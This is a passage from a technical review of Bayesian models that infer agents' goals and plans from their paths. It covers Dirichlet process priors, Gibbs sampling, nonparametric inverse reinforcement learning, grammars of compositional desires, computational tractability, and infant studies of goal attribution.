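A common prior for this problem is the *Dirichlet process*, which puts no upper limit on the number of plans. The easiest way to understand it is through an equivalent description called the *Chinese restaurant process*. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time and choose a table. Here the customers are paths, and all the paths at one table come from the same plan. The first customer sits at the first table. Customer number i then chooses as follows, where n_k is the number of customers already at table k:

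P(join table k) = n_k / (i − 1 + α)

P(start a new table) = α / (i − 1 + α)

Each new table gets a plan drawn from a *base distribution* P₀ over all possible plans. The *concentration parameter* α controls how likely new tables are to appear. The data table lists the number of plans an observer would expect before seeing where any of the paths go.

| α | 8 paths | 100 paths | 1,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
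| 0.015 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

The expected number of plans keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because a new path is increasingly likely to join a plan that many others already share.

### One round of Gibbs sampling

*Gibbs sampling* approximates the posterior without listing every grouping. It starts with a guess about all the unknowns and then redraws them one at a time, holding the others fixed. Over many rounds, the fraction in which a plan appears approaches that plan's posterior probability.

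A round has two steps. In the first, the sampler removes each path in turn from its table and seats it again as if it had arrived last. (The order of arrival makes no difference to the probability of a seating plan, so this is legitimate.) The choice now depends on fit as well as on popularity:

P(table k) ∝ n_k × P(path | plan k)

P(new table) ∝ α × Σ P(path | plan g) × P₀(g)

The sum runs over all possible plans, so it is the marginal likelihood from earlier.

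On the 5-by-5 lattice, suppose three paths are assigned to a table whose plan is to reach (5,5) by way of (3,2), and one is assigned to a table whose plan has no subgoal. The fifth path, the central staircase, has not yet been assigned. If P₀ gives equal weight to the simple goal and to each of the 34 possible subgoals, and α is 1, the chances for its assignment are as follows.

| Choice | Weight from seating | Likelihood of the staircase | Probability |
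|---|---|---|---|
| Join "by way of (3,2)" | 3 | 1/100 | 83% |
| Join "no subgoal" | 1 | 1/252 | 11% |
| Start a new table | 1 | 1/438 (average) | 6% |

With α at 0.015, the probability of a new table falls to 0.1%.

In the second step, the sampler redraws the plan at each table, given all the paths now sitting there:

P(plan | paths at the table) ∝ P₀(plan) × Π P(path | plan)

where Π means that the likelihoods of the paths are multiplied together. Suppose the staircase has joined the first table, and its four paths have only (3,2) in common between the start and the end. Any other subgoal would rule out at least one of them. The subgoal at (3,2) makes the four paths together about 40 times as probable as no subgoal does, so the table keeps its plan with a probability of 98%.

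### Shared plans in the warehouse

Nakahashi and colleagues used this method in the warehouse study described earlier, in which people inferred workers' item lists from their paths. The warehouse had three delivery points and nine items in three rows. A worker could deliver at most one item from each row, so there were 63 possible lists of one to three items. Each of the 22 jobs had one or two lists. On some jobs the workers had to leave the shortest route to collect an item, and on others every path was a shortest route.

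The researchers used each of four models to calculate the probability that a list had produced at least one of the job's eight paths. They then compared these probabilities with the proportion of participants who chose each list.

| Model | How it infers the lists | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Lets paths share lists, using the Chinese restaurant process | 0.973 |
| Independent | Applies Bayes' rule to each path separately | 0.644 |
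| Copy | Takes the longest list that fits each path | 0.495 |
| Logical possibility | Scores a list by the share of paths that contain it | 0.267 |

The independent model is the most informative comparison. It has the same planner and the same prior over lists as the full model, and differs only in that it doesn't share lists across paths. Its weakness is that each extra path raises the probability it assigns to a list having been used at least once. If each of eight paths gives a list a probability of 20%, that probability is 83%.

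The earlier job in which workers needed only item 5 shows how sharing prevents this. Every path detoured to that item. Suppose four paths also passed item 8 and the other four passed item 2, and that a worker leaving item 5 had an even chance of passing either. The list [5, 8] then makes each of the first four paths twice as probable as [5] does, and [2, 5] does the same for the other four.

Considered alone, each path favours a longer list over [5] by two to one. The independent model would therefore give a probability of at least 96% that each of the lists [5], [5, 8] and [2, 5] is in use. The full model can put all eight paths at one table with the list [5]. Two tables with the longer lists would fit the paths better by a factor of 256, or 5.5 nats, but adding the second table lowers the log-probability by 13.3 nats. The full model therefore gives more than 99% of the probability to [5]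 alone.

A list that leaves out item 5 has negligible probability, because workers in the model were very reliable. Each step in the warehouse carried a penalty of 2, and workers could move only up, left or right, so even the smallest detour, one step sideways and one back, added a penalty of 4. With β at 6, explaining that detour as noise would lower the log-probability by about 24 nats.

The model did not add a new list because new lists have a low prior probability, not because it favours short ones. Nakahashi and colleagues gave all 63 lists the same base probability, and 54 of them have two or three items. If all eight workers had passed item 8 after item 5, the odds in this example would have been 256 to 1 for [5, 8] over [5]. From a single path, the model would favour the longest list that fits, as the Copy model does, though less confidently. With seven paths already at one table,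 the eighth joins them with weight 7, while a new table has weight 0.015, the value of α, a difference of 6.1 nats. Any particular new list also has a base probability of only 1/63, which adds 4.1 nats. The log prior probability of a particular new list is therefore about 10 nats lower than that of joining the others.

Several paths can share this penalty. If four of the eight paths move to a new list together, the penalty is the 13.3 nats from the item-5 example, or 3.3 per path. A lone exception has to offset all 10 nats by itself, so a recurring pattern is much easier to accept as a second plan.

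In another job, the lists were [1] and [3], and every path was an efficient route to the delivery point. People and the full model still inferred both lists correctly. Because no path included a detour, the evidence had to come from how often workers passed these items when other routes would have been just as short.

The correlation of 0.973 overstates how closely the model tracks people's reasoning. The comparison covered every list in every job, and most of the lists must have been ones that neither people nor the model considered likely, which are easy to agree on. But the other three models had the same advantage and did much worse, so the model's ranking above them is more convincing than the correlation itself. The researchers also gave no reason for setting α to 0.015, a value at which an observer expects a single list 96% of the time before seeing any paths. Participants may have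 expected something else, since they had been through a training phase and then saw jobs with two lists.

Another weakness that Nakahashi and colleagues pointed out is that, in their model, the chance of choosing a plan depends only on how often workers have used it, whereas real people also consider which plan is efficient that day. For example, a commuter choosing between two markets will probably visit the one nearer to that day's starting point.

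### Using inferred plans to help someone

The same researchers tested whether a program could use these inferences to assist a worker. A simulated worker randomly chose a delivery point and one of its item lists, then set off. A simulated helper, which had seen earlier paths but not the lists, watched the worker's first steps. Once the probability of some item in the third row passed a threshold, the helper announced that it would fetch that item, and the worker replanned without it. If no item passed the threshold, the helper did nothing.

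A completed delivery earned 100 points and each action lost 2. The researchers tried arrangements with one item per list, two items per list, and two alternative lists for each delivery point. They ran the task 99 times for every set of inferred lists and repeated the whole procedure five times for each arrangement.

The helper with the full model generally scored higher than the helpers with the other three models. After observing only a few paths, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists. Its scores were stable once it had seen more than two paths, while the other helpers' scores varied with which paths they had seen. This is a useful check that inferring fewer lists leads to better decisions, but it is an easy test because the workers were simulated, always took the best action and chose from a fixed set of lists, much as the model assumed.

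### Dividing a single path into subgoals

In the warehouse model, each customer in the restaurant is a whole path. Michini and How made each customer a single step, so the tables are the subgoals within a demonstration. To save computation, they allowed subgoals only at places the agent had visited. The method then solves one planning problem for each visited place, no matter how many rounds of sampling follow.

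The tests used a 20-by-20 grid where a move went in the chosen direction only 70% of the time. In the first test, the agent headed for three subgoals in turn. The subgoal method found all three locations within 100 rounds, although it remained uncertain which subgoal some steps belonged to. In the second, the agent had a single reward that depended on its distance from six points, and the method performed about as well as three existing algorithms designed for that case. In the third, the agent visited three places and returned to its starting point. The other algorithms failed because each fit one fixed reward to the whole loop, but the subgoal method recovered all four targets.

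The measure of success in these comparisons was the number of observed steps that the learned policy failed to reproduce. Extra subgoals can nearly always improve this measure of fit, so it can't rule out overfitting. The recovery of the correct subgoals in the first and third tests is better evidence against it.

The restaurant prior doesn't depend on the order in which customers arrive. When the customers are steps, a walk with five steps towards the market and five towards home therefore has the same prior probability whether the agent changes target once or after every step. The prior limits the number of subgoals but not the number of switches between them, which is why Šošić and colleagues found that stray steps misled the method so easily.

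To fix this, they used a *distance-dependent* Chinese restaurant process. Each step links to another step or to itself, and links between steps close together in time are more probable. Steps in a connected chain share a subgoal. A single stray step in a steady walk therefore tends to get the same subgoal as its neighbours. In a second version, the links join nearby places instead of nearby moments, so the agent's subgoal depends only on where it is.

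Šošić and colleagues also changed the likelihood. In the earlier method, a larger reward at the subgoal has the same effect as a higher β, so the agent's assumed reliability depends on the arbitrary size of the reward. The earlier method also gave implausibly high probabilities to subgoals in corners and along edges, because those states are harder to leave. The new version rescales Q in every state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst 0, which removes the first problem and reduces the second.

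To test the new method on real movements, the researchers guided a robot arm by hand through eight tasks and marked the subgoals themselves. The method reduced the typical distance between the inferred and marked subgoals by more than 70% on average. The researchers acknowledged that their marks were somewhat subjective near the transitions between subgoals. The comparison doesn't separate the new prior's contribution to the gain from the new likelihood's.

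In simulations with 100 states and randomly placed rewards, the new method outperformed the alternatives even when too many states had rewards for a few subgoals to summarise. One alternative inferred subgoals by the old method and only afterwards considered which states were close together, whereas the new method used that information during the inference.

### How recent studies set the number

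Much recent work on dividing behaviour into parts chooses the number of parts without Bayesian inference. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) assume a fixed number of *intentions*, each with its own reward, and train a small neural network to estimate which one is active at each step. They applied the method to ten thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 locations for seven hours and to people operating a robot arm remotely, and measured how well models with different numbers of intentions fitted behaviour held back from training.

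| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm, held-out log-likelihood | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

The fit improves with every added intention, so the researchers could not use fit alone to decide how many to include. They chose three for the mice because adding more brought smaller gains and an earlier study had also used three. They interpreted these intentions as seeking water, going home and exploring, and penalised rapid switching between them. For the robot arm they chose four, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret.

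The steady improvement may arise partly because the network uses each action to estimate the intention behind it. If the held-out score uses those estimates, extra intentions can raise the score without making the next action easier to predict.

In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) faced a similar choice with 2,938 people playing games in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared project. They chose two intentions, cooperating and defecting, because going from one to two improved held-out fit the most. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a rough substitute for the marginal likelihood in which lower values are better, favoured a single intention, rising by 75 with the second and by more with each later one. But these increases consist almost entirely of BIC's penalty for extra parameters, apparently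 because the researchers entered the fit as an average per decision rather than a total over all decisions. If so, these BIC values are little help in choosing the number of intentions.

They classified 21.4% of the players as "Switchers", whose inferred intention changed in nearly half of all rounds. They regard this as a distinct way of making decisions, but a player who switches between two possible intentions half the time is hard to tell from one who chooses at random, because the intention in one round doesn't help predict the intention in the next.

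In robotics, a simple rule often determines the number of subgoals. *GHOST* (2026) places a subgoal wherever the robot's gripper opens or closes. For demonstrations by people, it uses subgoals marked by hand. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) divides a task at gripper events and whenever a door or drawer opens or closes. Such rules suit tasks that involve picking things up and putting them down, but they would find no subgoals in a commuter's walk. They can also produce false subgoals from accidental events. *SparTa* (2026), a study of 950 robot demonstrations of 27 tasks, reports that its method treated brief accidental contacts, such as a bump against a cabinet door, as separate parts of the task.

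Some researchers still infer the number. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a Dirichlet process to group demonstrations by the reward behind them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built on that method. They simulated 20 paths, half by an agent that sought red objects and avoided blue ones and half by an agent that did the opposite. With α at 5, the expected number of groups under the prior is about eight, but after 500 rounds of sampling the method had found two and assigned every path correctly. The averaging explains how it could settle on so few. A reward drawn at random seldom fits a path as well as one already fitted to similar paths, so a new group is unlikely even when α is high.

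The method had trouble telling three types of agent apart. On a grid containing all the relevant colours, it found three groups only briefly and kept merging two types whose paths overlapped. No prior on the number of groups can separate plans that lead to nearly the same behaviour.

### Can the Dirichlet process count?

Statisticians have a more basic objection, which is that these models can fail to find the true number of clusters however much data they are given. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, considered data from a single bell curve, analysed with a Dirichlet process that allows any number of bell curves of the same width. They proved that as the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster goes to 0, when it should approach 1. Their *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number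 of components* (2013) shows that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number of components in a much wider range of models. These include essentially all families of discrete distributions, so the objection isn't limited to continuous measurements.

The seating rule suggests why this happens. Suppose N paths all come from one plan. The prior odds that a particular path has its own table are about α/N and shrink as N grows. But any of the N paths could be the one alone, so the odds that some path sits alone stay near α. The number of extra tables that remain then depends on how well new plans fit the paths seated alone. In the item-5 example, the low α and the 63 possible lists keep the error well below 1%, but watching more workers would not reduce it to zero.

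One reply is that the observer often doesn't need to know the number of clusters. Miller and Harrison accept that these models may be well suited to estimating the overall distribution of the data. An extra plan that accounts for only one path makes almost no difference when predicting a commuter's next walk, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how many different errands the commuter has.

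The theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit. Another reply, from *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), is that their consequences for a finite sample are hard to assess, and that the choice of α may matter more. The simulation by Katupilla and Lakshminath suggests that how long the sampler runs can matter too. After 300 rounds, the sampler found three or four groups instead of two at every value of α from 1 to 10. At α = 5, running it for 500 rounds corrected the error, so the overcount there came from stopping too early, not from the effect the theorems describe.

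One way to repair the prior is to use a *mixture of finite mixtures*, which assumes that the number of plans is finite but unknown and gives that number its own prior. Under suitable conditions, the posterior converges to the true number, provided that no combination of fewer plans could produce the same behaviour. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), which extends the negative result to a broader class of priors, notes that a mixture of finite mixtures is harder to compute when there are many components. It also describes a procedure that merges similar clusters and discards very small ones after inference. Its other alternative is to give α a prior and learn it from the data, which can restore convergence for the Dirichlet process itself.

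## Simplicity when goals are built from rules or programs

All the goals so far have been lists of places to visit in a fixed order, but many everyday goals don't fit that form. A commuter may want to get cash, then buy dinner at either the market or the bakery, and avoid the street where a talkative colleague lives. An observer can't list every such goal as a separate hypothesis, because there are endlessly many. The observer can instead use a small language whose parts combine into any number of goals, with a rule that gives each goal a prior.

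### A grammar that builds goals

A *probabilistic grammar* builds a goal by choosing one rule at a time. Suppose the observer's map has four places, A to D, and the grammar has these rules.

| Rule | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Visit one place | 1/2 | 1 |
| One goal, then another | 1/4 | 2 |
| One goal or another | 1/8 | 3 |
| A goal, while avoiding one place | 1/8 | 3 |

Wherever a rule calls for a goal, the grammar chooses a rule again. Wherever a rule calls for a place, the grammar picks one of the four with equal probability, which takes 2 bits. The prior probability of the finished goal is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so the goal's length in bits is the sum of the choices' lengths in bits.

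| Goal | Bits | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1/8 |
| A then B | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 1/256 |
| A then (B or C), avoiding D | 5 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 19 | 1/524,288 |

In the last row, avoiding D takes 5 bits, "then" takes 2, "or" takes 3, and each of the three places to visit takes 3. Each extra part multiplies the prior by a number below 1, so extending a goal always makes it less probable. There are infinitely many goals, but their priors add up to 1, because applying a rule leaves on average 7/8 of a goal to be built, so the process eventually stops.

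Both penalties described earlier appear here. "A then B" takes 5 more bits (3.5 nats) than "B". Two of those bits identify the subgoal and are the implicit penalty. The other three come from the probabilities of the rules and are the explicit penalty.

Two additions to a goal can have the same prior but may need different amounts of evidence. Suppose the grammar can name any of the 34 points between the start and the end of the 5-by-5 lattice. "(3,2), then (5,5)" and "(5,5), avoiding (3,2)" each have 1/272 of the prior of "(5,5)" alone. Of the 252 paths, 100 pass through (3,2) and 152 miss it. Each observed path through the point multiplies the odds that the agent wants to visit it by 2.52, while each path that misses it multiplies the odds of avoidance by 1.66. Visiting becomes the better explanation after seven paths through the point, but avoidance needs twelve paths that miss it, because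 an agent with no interest in the point would usually miss it too.

### Testing a grammar of desires

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, tested a grammar with the operators And, Or and Then, and a prior that penalised longer expressions. In their model, one desire can allow several plans. Someone who wants either tea or both coffee and milk, followed by a scone, can get the scone after getting the tea, or after getting the coffee and milk in either order. The agent usually picks the plan that takes the least effort and carries it out efficiently. To find the likelihood of a path, the observer adds up the path's probability under each plan, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose that plan.

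The researchers showed 33 people 19 pictures of an agent's route among three locations on one or two days. For each picture, participants rated three possible desires from 0 to 10. The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the ratings, compared with 0.80 for a second model with the same length penalty. This second model gave a desire a likelihood of 1 if the route satisfied it and 0 otherwise, without considering which other routes the agent might have taken.

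The difference between the models is clearest when the agent goes to A and then to C. "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, so the length penalty can't separate them. But an agent that wanted both in any order would have had two equally good routes, so the observed route is only half as probable under "A and C" as under "A then C". The Bayesian Occam's razor therefore penalises "A and C" for being more flexible. People also preferred "A then C", and they became more confident that the order mattered when the agent repeated the route on a second day. In the model, the second day raises the advantage of "A then C" from a factor of two to about four.

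Velez-Ginorio's later master's thesis, *Compositional desires as compositional programs* (2021), reported two more experiments with 30 participants each. In one, people saw only part of the agent's route. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.96, compared with 0.50 for a model that largely ignored travel costs. In the other, people watched a worker move among machines and inferred the procedure for maintaining a factory. The model's correlation was again 0.96, and the comparison model's was 0.06. In one case, the worker went to machine B and then to A without finishing the job. Participants still considered "B then A then C" plausible, while the comparison model favored short procedures too strongly.

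These results are good evidence that people consider what else an agent could have done, but weaker evidence that people penalise length, because every comparison model kept the length penalty. Participants also rated only three options per picture, which the researchers chose using the models' predictions, so they never had to think of a complicated desire themselves.

### A new word can change which goal is simpler

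The four-rule grammar has no rule for "and", so "A and B" in any order has to be written as "(A then B) or (B then A)", which takes 19 bits. "A then (B or C)" takes only 14. If the observer adds a rule for "and" and splits the probability of "or" equally between the two, each has probability 1/16.

| Goal | Bits without "and" | Bits with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19 | 10 |
| A then (B or C) | 14 | 15 |

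Before the change, "A then (B or C)" has 32 times the prior of "A and B". Afterwards the ratio is reversed, although the agent and the map are the same. As with the spacing of a grid, the observer's way of describing the world affects the size of the penalty, but here it also changes which of the two goals counts as simpler.

The same ambiguity affects models that researchers have tested. Velez-Ginorio's thesis measures an expression's complexity by the number of rules needed to build it, and defines And as shorthand for a combination of Or and Then. "A and C" takes three rules if And counts as one rule, but seven if it has to be written out in full. "(A or B) then C" takes five either way. For the route from A to C, the 2017 model ranked "A and C" above "(A or B) then C". The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the expressions, but "A and C" is simpler only if And counts as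 a single rule.

Velez-Ginorio recognised that a different syntax would produce different priors and judgements, and suggested using behavioural experiments to find the language that best matches people. The thesis didn't compare alternative syntaxes. Letting the observer define new words partly solves the problem of dependence on syntax. Defining "and" lengthens the description once, and the observer can then reuse the word to describe many agents' goals. If people often want two things in any order, the word soon saves more bits than its definition takes.

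Researchers can also learn from examples which goals people have. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games into short programs that score a player's actions. The programs can express order and prohibitions. One game requires the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

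Length alone would be a poor guide to which goals people propose. "Stack the balls" is as short as "stack the blocks", but no participant proposed stacking balls. People reused some structures heavily and invented many others. Of the 126 kinds of expression in the programs, the five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

Instead of using a grammar prior, Davidson and colleagues scored each program with a weighted sum of 89 features, including its size, its depth, and signs of redundancy and of whether its parts belonged together. They learned the weights by comparing the human games with randomly damaged versions, then searched for new programs with high scores. When 100 other people rated the games, generated games of the same general type as human ones did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity.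 Generated games of types that no participant had invented seemed less human-like and were harder to understand.

The score therefore seems less trustworthy for unfamiliar kinds of goals. Davidson and colleagues used it to create goals, not to infer them from behaviour. An inverse-planning model could turn such a score into a prior, and a long but sensible goal could then have a higher prior than a short, odd one. The ratings don't show whether this would make the inferences more accurate.

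### When there are too many goals to check

A prior can only rank the goals that the observer considers. With just "then" and "or", the four places give 32 expressions that mention two places, 512 that mention three and 10,240 that mention four. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues listed expressions starting with the simplest and stopped at a chosen point. A goal beyond that point gets zero probability, however well it fits the agent's path.

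Some models avoid the problem because the observer doesn't need to list every hypothesis. In the changing-goal model, three possible goals over 13 steps give about 1.6 million sequences. But an observer can find the best sequence by keeping a score for each goal and updating it after every step, which takes only about a hundred small calculations. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, proved that all three of Baker and colleagues' models allow methods of this kind and so are *tractable*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

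Those models assume that the agent pursues only one goal at a time. In Blokpoel's counterexample, a boy whose stomach is rumbling finds a sour apple in the kitchen, puts it aside and keeps searching until he finds a candy bar. His mother infers that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. If an agent might have any combination of 30 such goals, there are more than a billion combinations to consider.

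Blokpoel proved that inferring combinations of goals is *NP-hard*, so computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions such as "X or Y or not Z". It turns any such puzzle into a goal-inference problem with a possible goal for each variable and an observed action for each condition. A method that always found the best combination of goals quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

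Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, gave an example of how much the growth rate of computing time matters. A problem of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds if the time grows with the square of the problem's size, but 130,312 days if the time doubles with each unit of size.

Watching the agent for longer or shorter doesn't remove the difficulty, because even a single action can depend on many goals at once. According to Blokpoel's thesis, the inference becomes tractable if the agent has only a few simultaneous goals, or if one combination of goals is much more probable than all the others. The proofs in the conference paper of the same title, by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010), also assume a limit on the number of values each variable can have. Zeppi and Blokpoel, summarising later results, listed this limit as a separate condition. Every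 known tractable case requires few alternatives for each goal, as well as either few goals or one combination that is much more probable than the rest.

A grammar removes that limit because each goal can be any of infinitely many expressions. Zeppi and Blokpoel considered whether teaching, imitation and social norms could make people predictable enough to restore it. These might reduce how many goals people pursue at once or make their actions less ambiguous, but the researchers knew of none that would limit the alternatives for each goal. They suggested that some other mental process might select the relevant alternatives.

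Approximation does not necessarily solve the problem either. Blokpoel pointed out that even finding an approximately best explanation can be intractable in general. If people do approximate, the thesis argues, researchers should describe the approximation and test it as the model of how people infer goals.

### Letting the path suggest the goals

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) develops such a model for a game called Block Words. A player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer tries to guess the word from the moves. Partly spelled words are the subgoals. The 9 to 11 blocks in each scenario could spell 145 to 807 words, so considering every word at every step would be slow.

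The model uses the latest move to suggest words. If the player puts I on top of a stack that reads NK, "pink" is a natural completion. A simple statistical model of letter sequences makes these suggestions, and inverse planning then checks them against the player's moves. After each move, the observer

1. proposes a few new words that would complete a partial word
2. gives each new word a weight that reflects its prior and how well it explains all the moves so far
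3. updates the weights of words already under consideration, using the latest move
4. keeps a small random sample, in which words with higher weights are more likely to survive

If the player next puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes much less probable, because someone spelling it would need the P free. A method that only did word completion would still suggest "pink".

The weight of a newly proposed word is

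weight = prior × likelihood ÷ probability of proposing the word

The division matters because the proposals depend on the path. In the earlier lamp-post example, the observer wrongly raised a goal's prior after seeing the path. Here the path can make the observer more likely to propose the lamp post without raising its prior. A goal that the observer is more likely to propose gets a correspondingly smaller weight each time it is proposed.

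Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model with 100 people, each of whom saw 8 of 16 scenarios. At several points, participants typed as many guesses as they liked and could remove earlier ones. The researchers compared these guesses with those from the combined model, from exact Bayesian inference over every possible word, and from the word suggestions alone. The table gives the overlap between each method's guesses and people's average guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. The combined model and the suggestions-only method each used two samples. The first column compares one half of the participants with the other.

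| Scenarios | People with each other | Combined model | Exact inference | Suggestions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Completing words is enough | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Some completions make no sense of the moves | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Early moves are misleading | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The word is long or uncommon | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

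The combined model's lead is largest where some obvious completions conflict with the player's moves, as "pink" did. This supports the claim that people filter their guesses by asking what a sensible player would do. With two samples, the model was about as accurate as exact inference and took 0.08 seconds per move on a laptop, while exact inference took 7.31 seconds.

The close match with only two samples is weaker evidence that people keep very few goals in mind. A correct guess earned a participant 10 cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which rewarded short lists. The researchers also gave every word on a participant's list equal probability. Someone who thought of ten words but listed the best two would look like someone who had thought of only two.

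The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 scenario responses because the participants had added guesses without ever removing any. They interpreted this as a failure to follow the instructions. If some of these people were instead failing to filter out bad guesses, excluding them made the combined model look better.

### Limited search as a second simplicity bias

In one scenario the word was "chump", but "jump" and "hump" seemed likely from the moves. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and the combined model with two samples didn't propose it until then either. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability earlier, even though its prior was lower than the common words' priors. The low prior therefore doesn't fully explain why people missed it, because they also had to think of the word.

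To see the effect of limited search, suppose two goals have the same prior and fit the path equally well, but each proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of being the market and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a visit to a sick friend. Dividing by these chances gives the visit 500 times as much weight as the market each time it is proposed, which makes up for its rarity if the observer draws many thousands of proposals. With only two proposals, the observer has a 0.2% chance of thinking of the visit. Most observers will therefore give it no probability, while the few who think of it may give it far too much.

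Unlike a prior penalty, this bias may remain however well the goal fits the path. An observer who gives a goal a 19-bit penalty can still accept it if it makes the path more than 19 bits more probable, but the fit doesn't matter if the observer never considers the goal. More evidence helps only if it brings the goal to mind, as the last block did for "chump".

Whether limited search favours simple goals depends on how the observer searches. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues listed expressions in order of complexity, which excludes every expression past the point where the list stops. In Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their word generator an extra 5% chance of stopping after each letter, because people find long words harder to guess. This makes the generator only about a fifth less likely to propose a word that is four letters longer. The generator mainly favoured familiar words that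 completed a visible stack.

Cues can also lead an observer towards a more complicated goal. A sharp turn at a corner draws attention to a possible subgoal there, and a misleading start can suggest a word that later moves make unlikely. In one such scenario, people kept "atom" and "custom" among their guesses. Limited search is therefore better described as a bias towards goals that come to mind easily, which are often but not always simple.

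Language models could suggest goals in settings that have no dictionary of possible answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed using them to learn which subgoals usually occur together, such as boiling water and adding tea. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses a language model more narrowly, to translate ordinary statements about an agent's beliefs into logical form. Bayesian inverse planning then determines how likely those statements are, given the agent's actions.

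A language model trained on ordinary text will probably propose common goals more often than rare ones. If the observer's prior also favours common goals, the observer has to divide by the probability of each proposal. Otherwise, rare goals are penalised twice, once in the search and again in the weighing. For a goal with a 19-bit prior, drawing proposals from that same prior would double the penalty to 38 bits.

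The correction is hard to calculate because a language model can express one goal in many sentences, and the probability of proposing the goal is the sum of the probabilities of all those sentences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, since their generator could reach the same word from different partial stacks. They divided by the probability of the word given the stack the generator had started from, which gives the right correction on average.

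## Whether infants and adults prefer simpler goals

The experiments described so far compared adults' judgements with models built for the same displays. Psychologists have also studied how infants interpret odd-looking actions and how adults choose between simple and complicated explanations. Most of these studies didn't use a model of planning, so they are a more independent check on whether people trade simplicity against fit.

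### A jumping circle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds an animated circle that jumped in a curve to reach another object. One group saw an obstacle of varying size between the two, and the circle always took close to the shortest path over it. The other group saw the same jump with nothing in the way.

The researchers repeated the scene until the infants were used to it. They then showed both groups a scene with the obstacle off to one side, where the circle either jumped as before or went straight to the object. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect.

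The infants who had seen the circle clear an obstacle looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, so novelty can't explain the difference. The other group looked equally long at both. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely reported that nine-month-olds also interpret the behaviour of animated figures in terms of goals.

### Pressing a lamp with the forehead

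In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király studied what infants copy. Each 14-month-old watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by pressing it with her forehead. For 14 infants, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands, while for another 13 her hands were free. A week later, the infants got the box.

Nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands used their foreheads (69%), compared with three of the 14 who had seen the blanket (21%). The difference is statistically significant, but by a standard chi-square test it would not have been if two of the nine had behaved differently.

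Gergely, Bekkering and Király suggested that infants copied the head press because they thought it must have some advantage, since the adult had chosen it over using her hands. On this account, the infants were making an inference about the best way to light the box. Baker and colleagues interpreted the copying as an inference about a more complex goal, in which the adult wanted to light the box and to do so with her head. Either inference could lead an infant to copy her.

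Every infant also pressed the box by hand at some point. The 2002 researchers attributed this to an automatic process, in which remembering the light prompts infants to touch the box in the most familiar way. So even they thought reasoning explained only part of what the infants did.

### How the 2006 model reproduces both results

Baker and colleagues simulated both experiments on a grid. In the first simulation, described in the earlier discussion of walls, the curved and straight paths were almost equally probable when no obstacle had explained the curve. In the second, based on the light box, they gave the model the same three curved paths with and without an obstacle. A subgoal on the curve represented the head press. With the obstacle, the model predicted that the next path would be straight. Without it, the model inferred the subgoal and predicted another curved path.

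The same rule can produce either indifference or a clear preference, depending on the amount of evidence. In the small detour from the section on repeated paths, the agent reaches a point two squares away by two diagonal steps. With β at 2, κ at 0.6 and 136 possible subgoals, an observer who has seen this detour several times should predict the next path as follows.

| Unexplained detours seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
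|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Straight, 5.5 to 1 | Straight, 3 to 1 | About even | Curved, 4 to 1 | Curved, 19 to 1 |

If an obstacle explains the detours, as in the earlier wall and bridge examples, the observer should expect the agent to take a straight path once the obstacle is gone.

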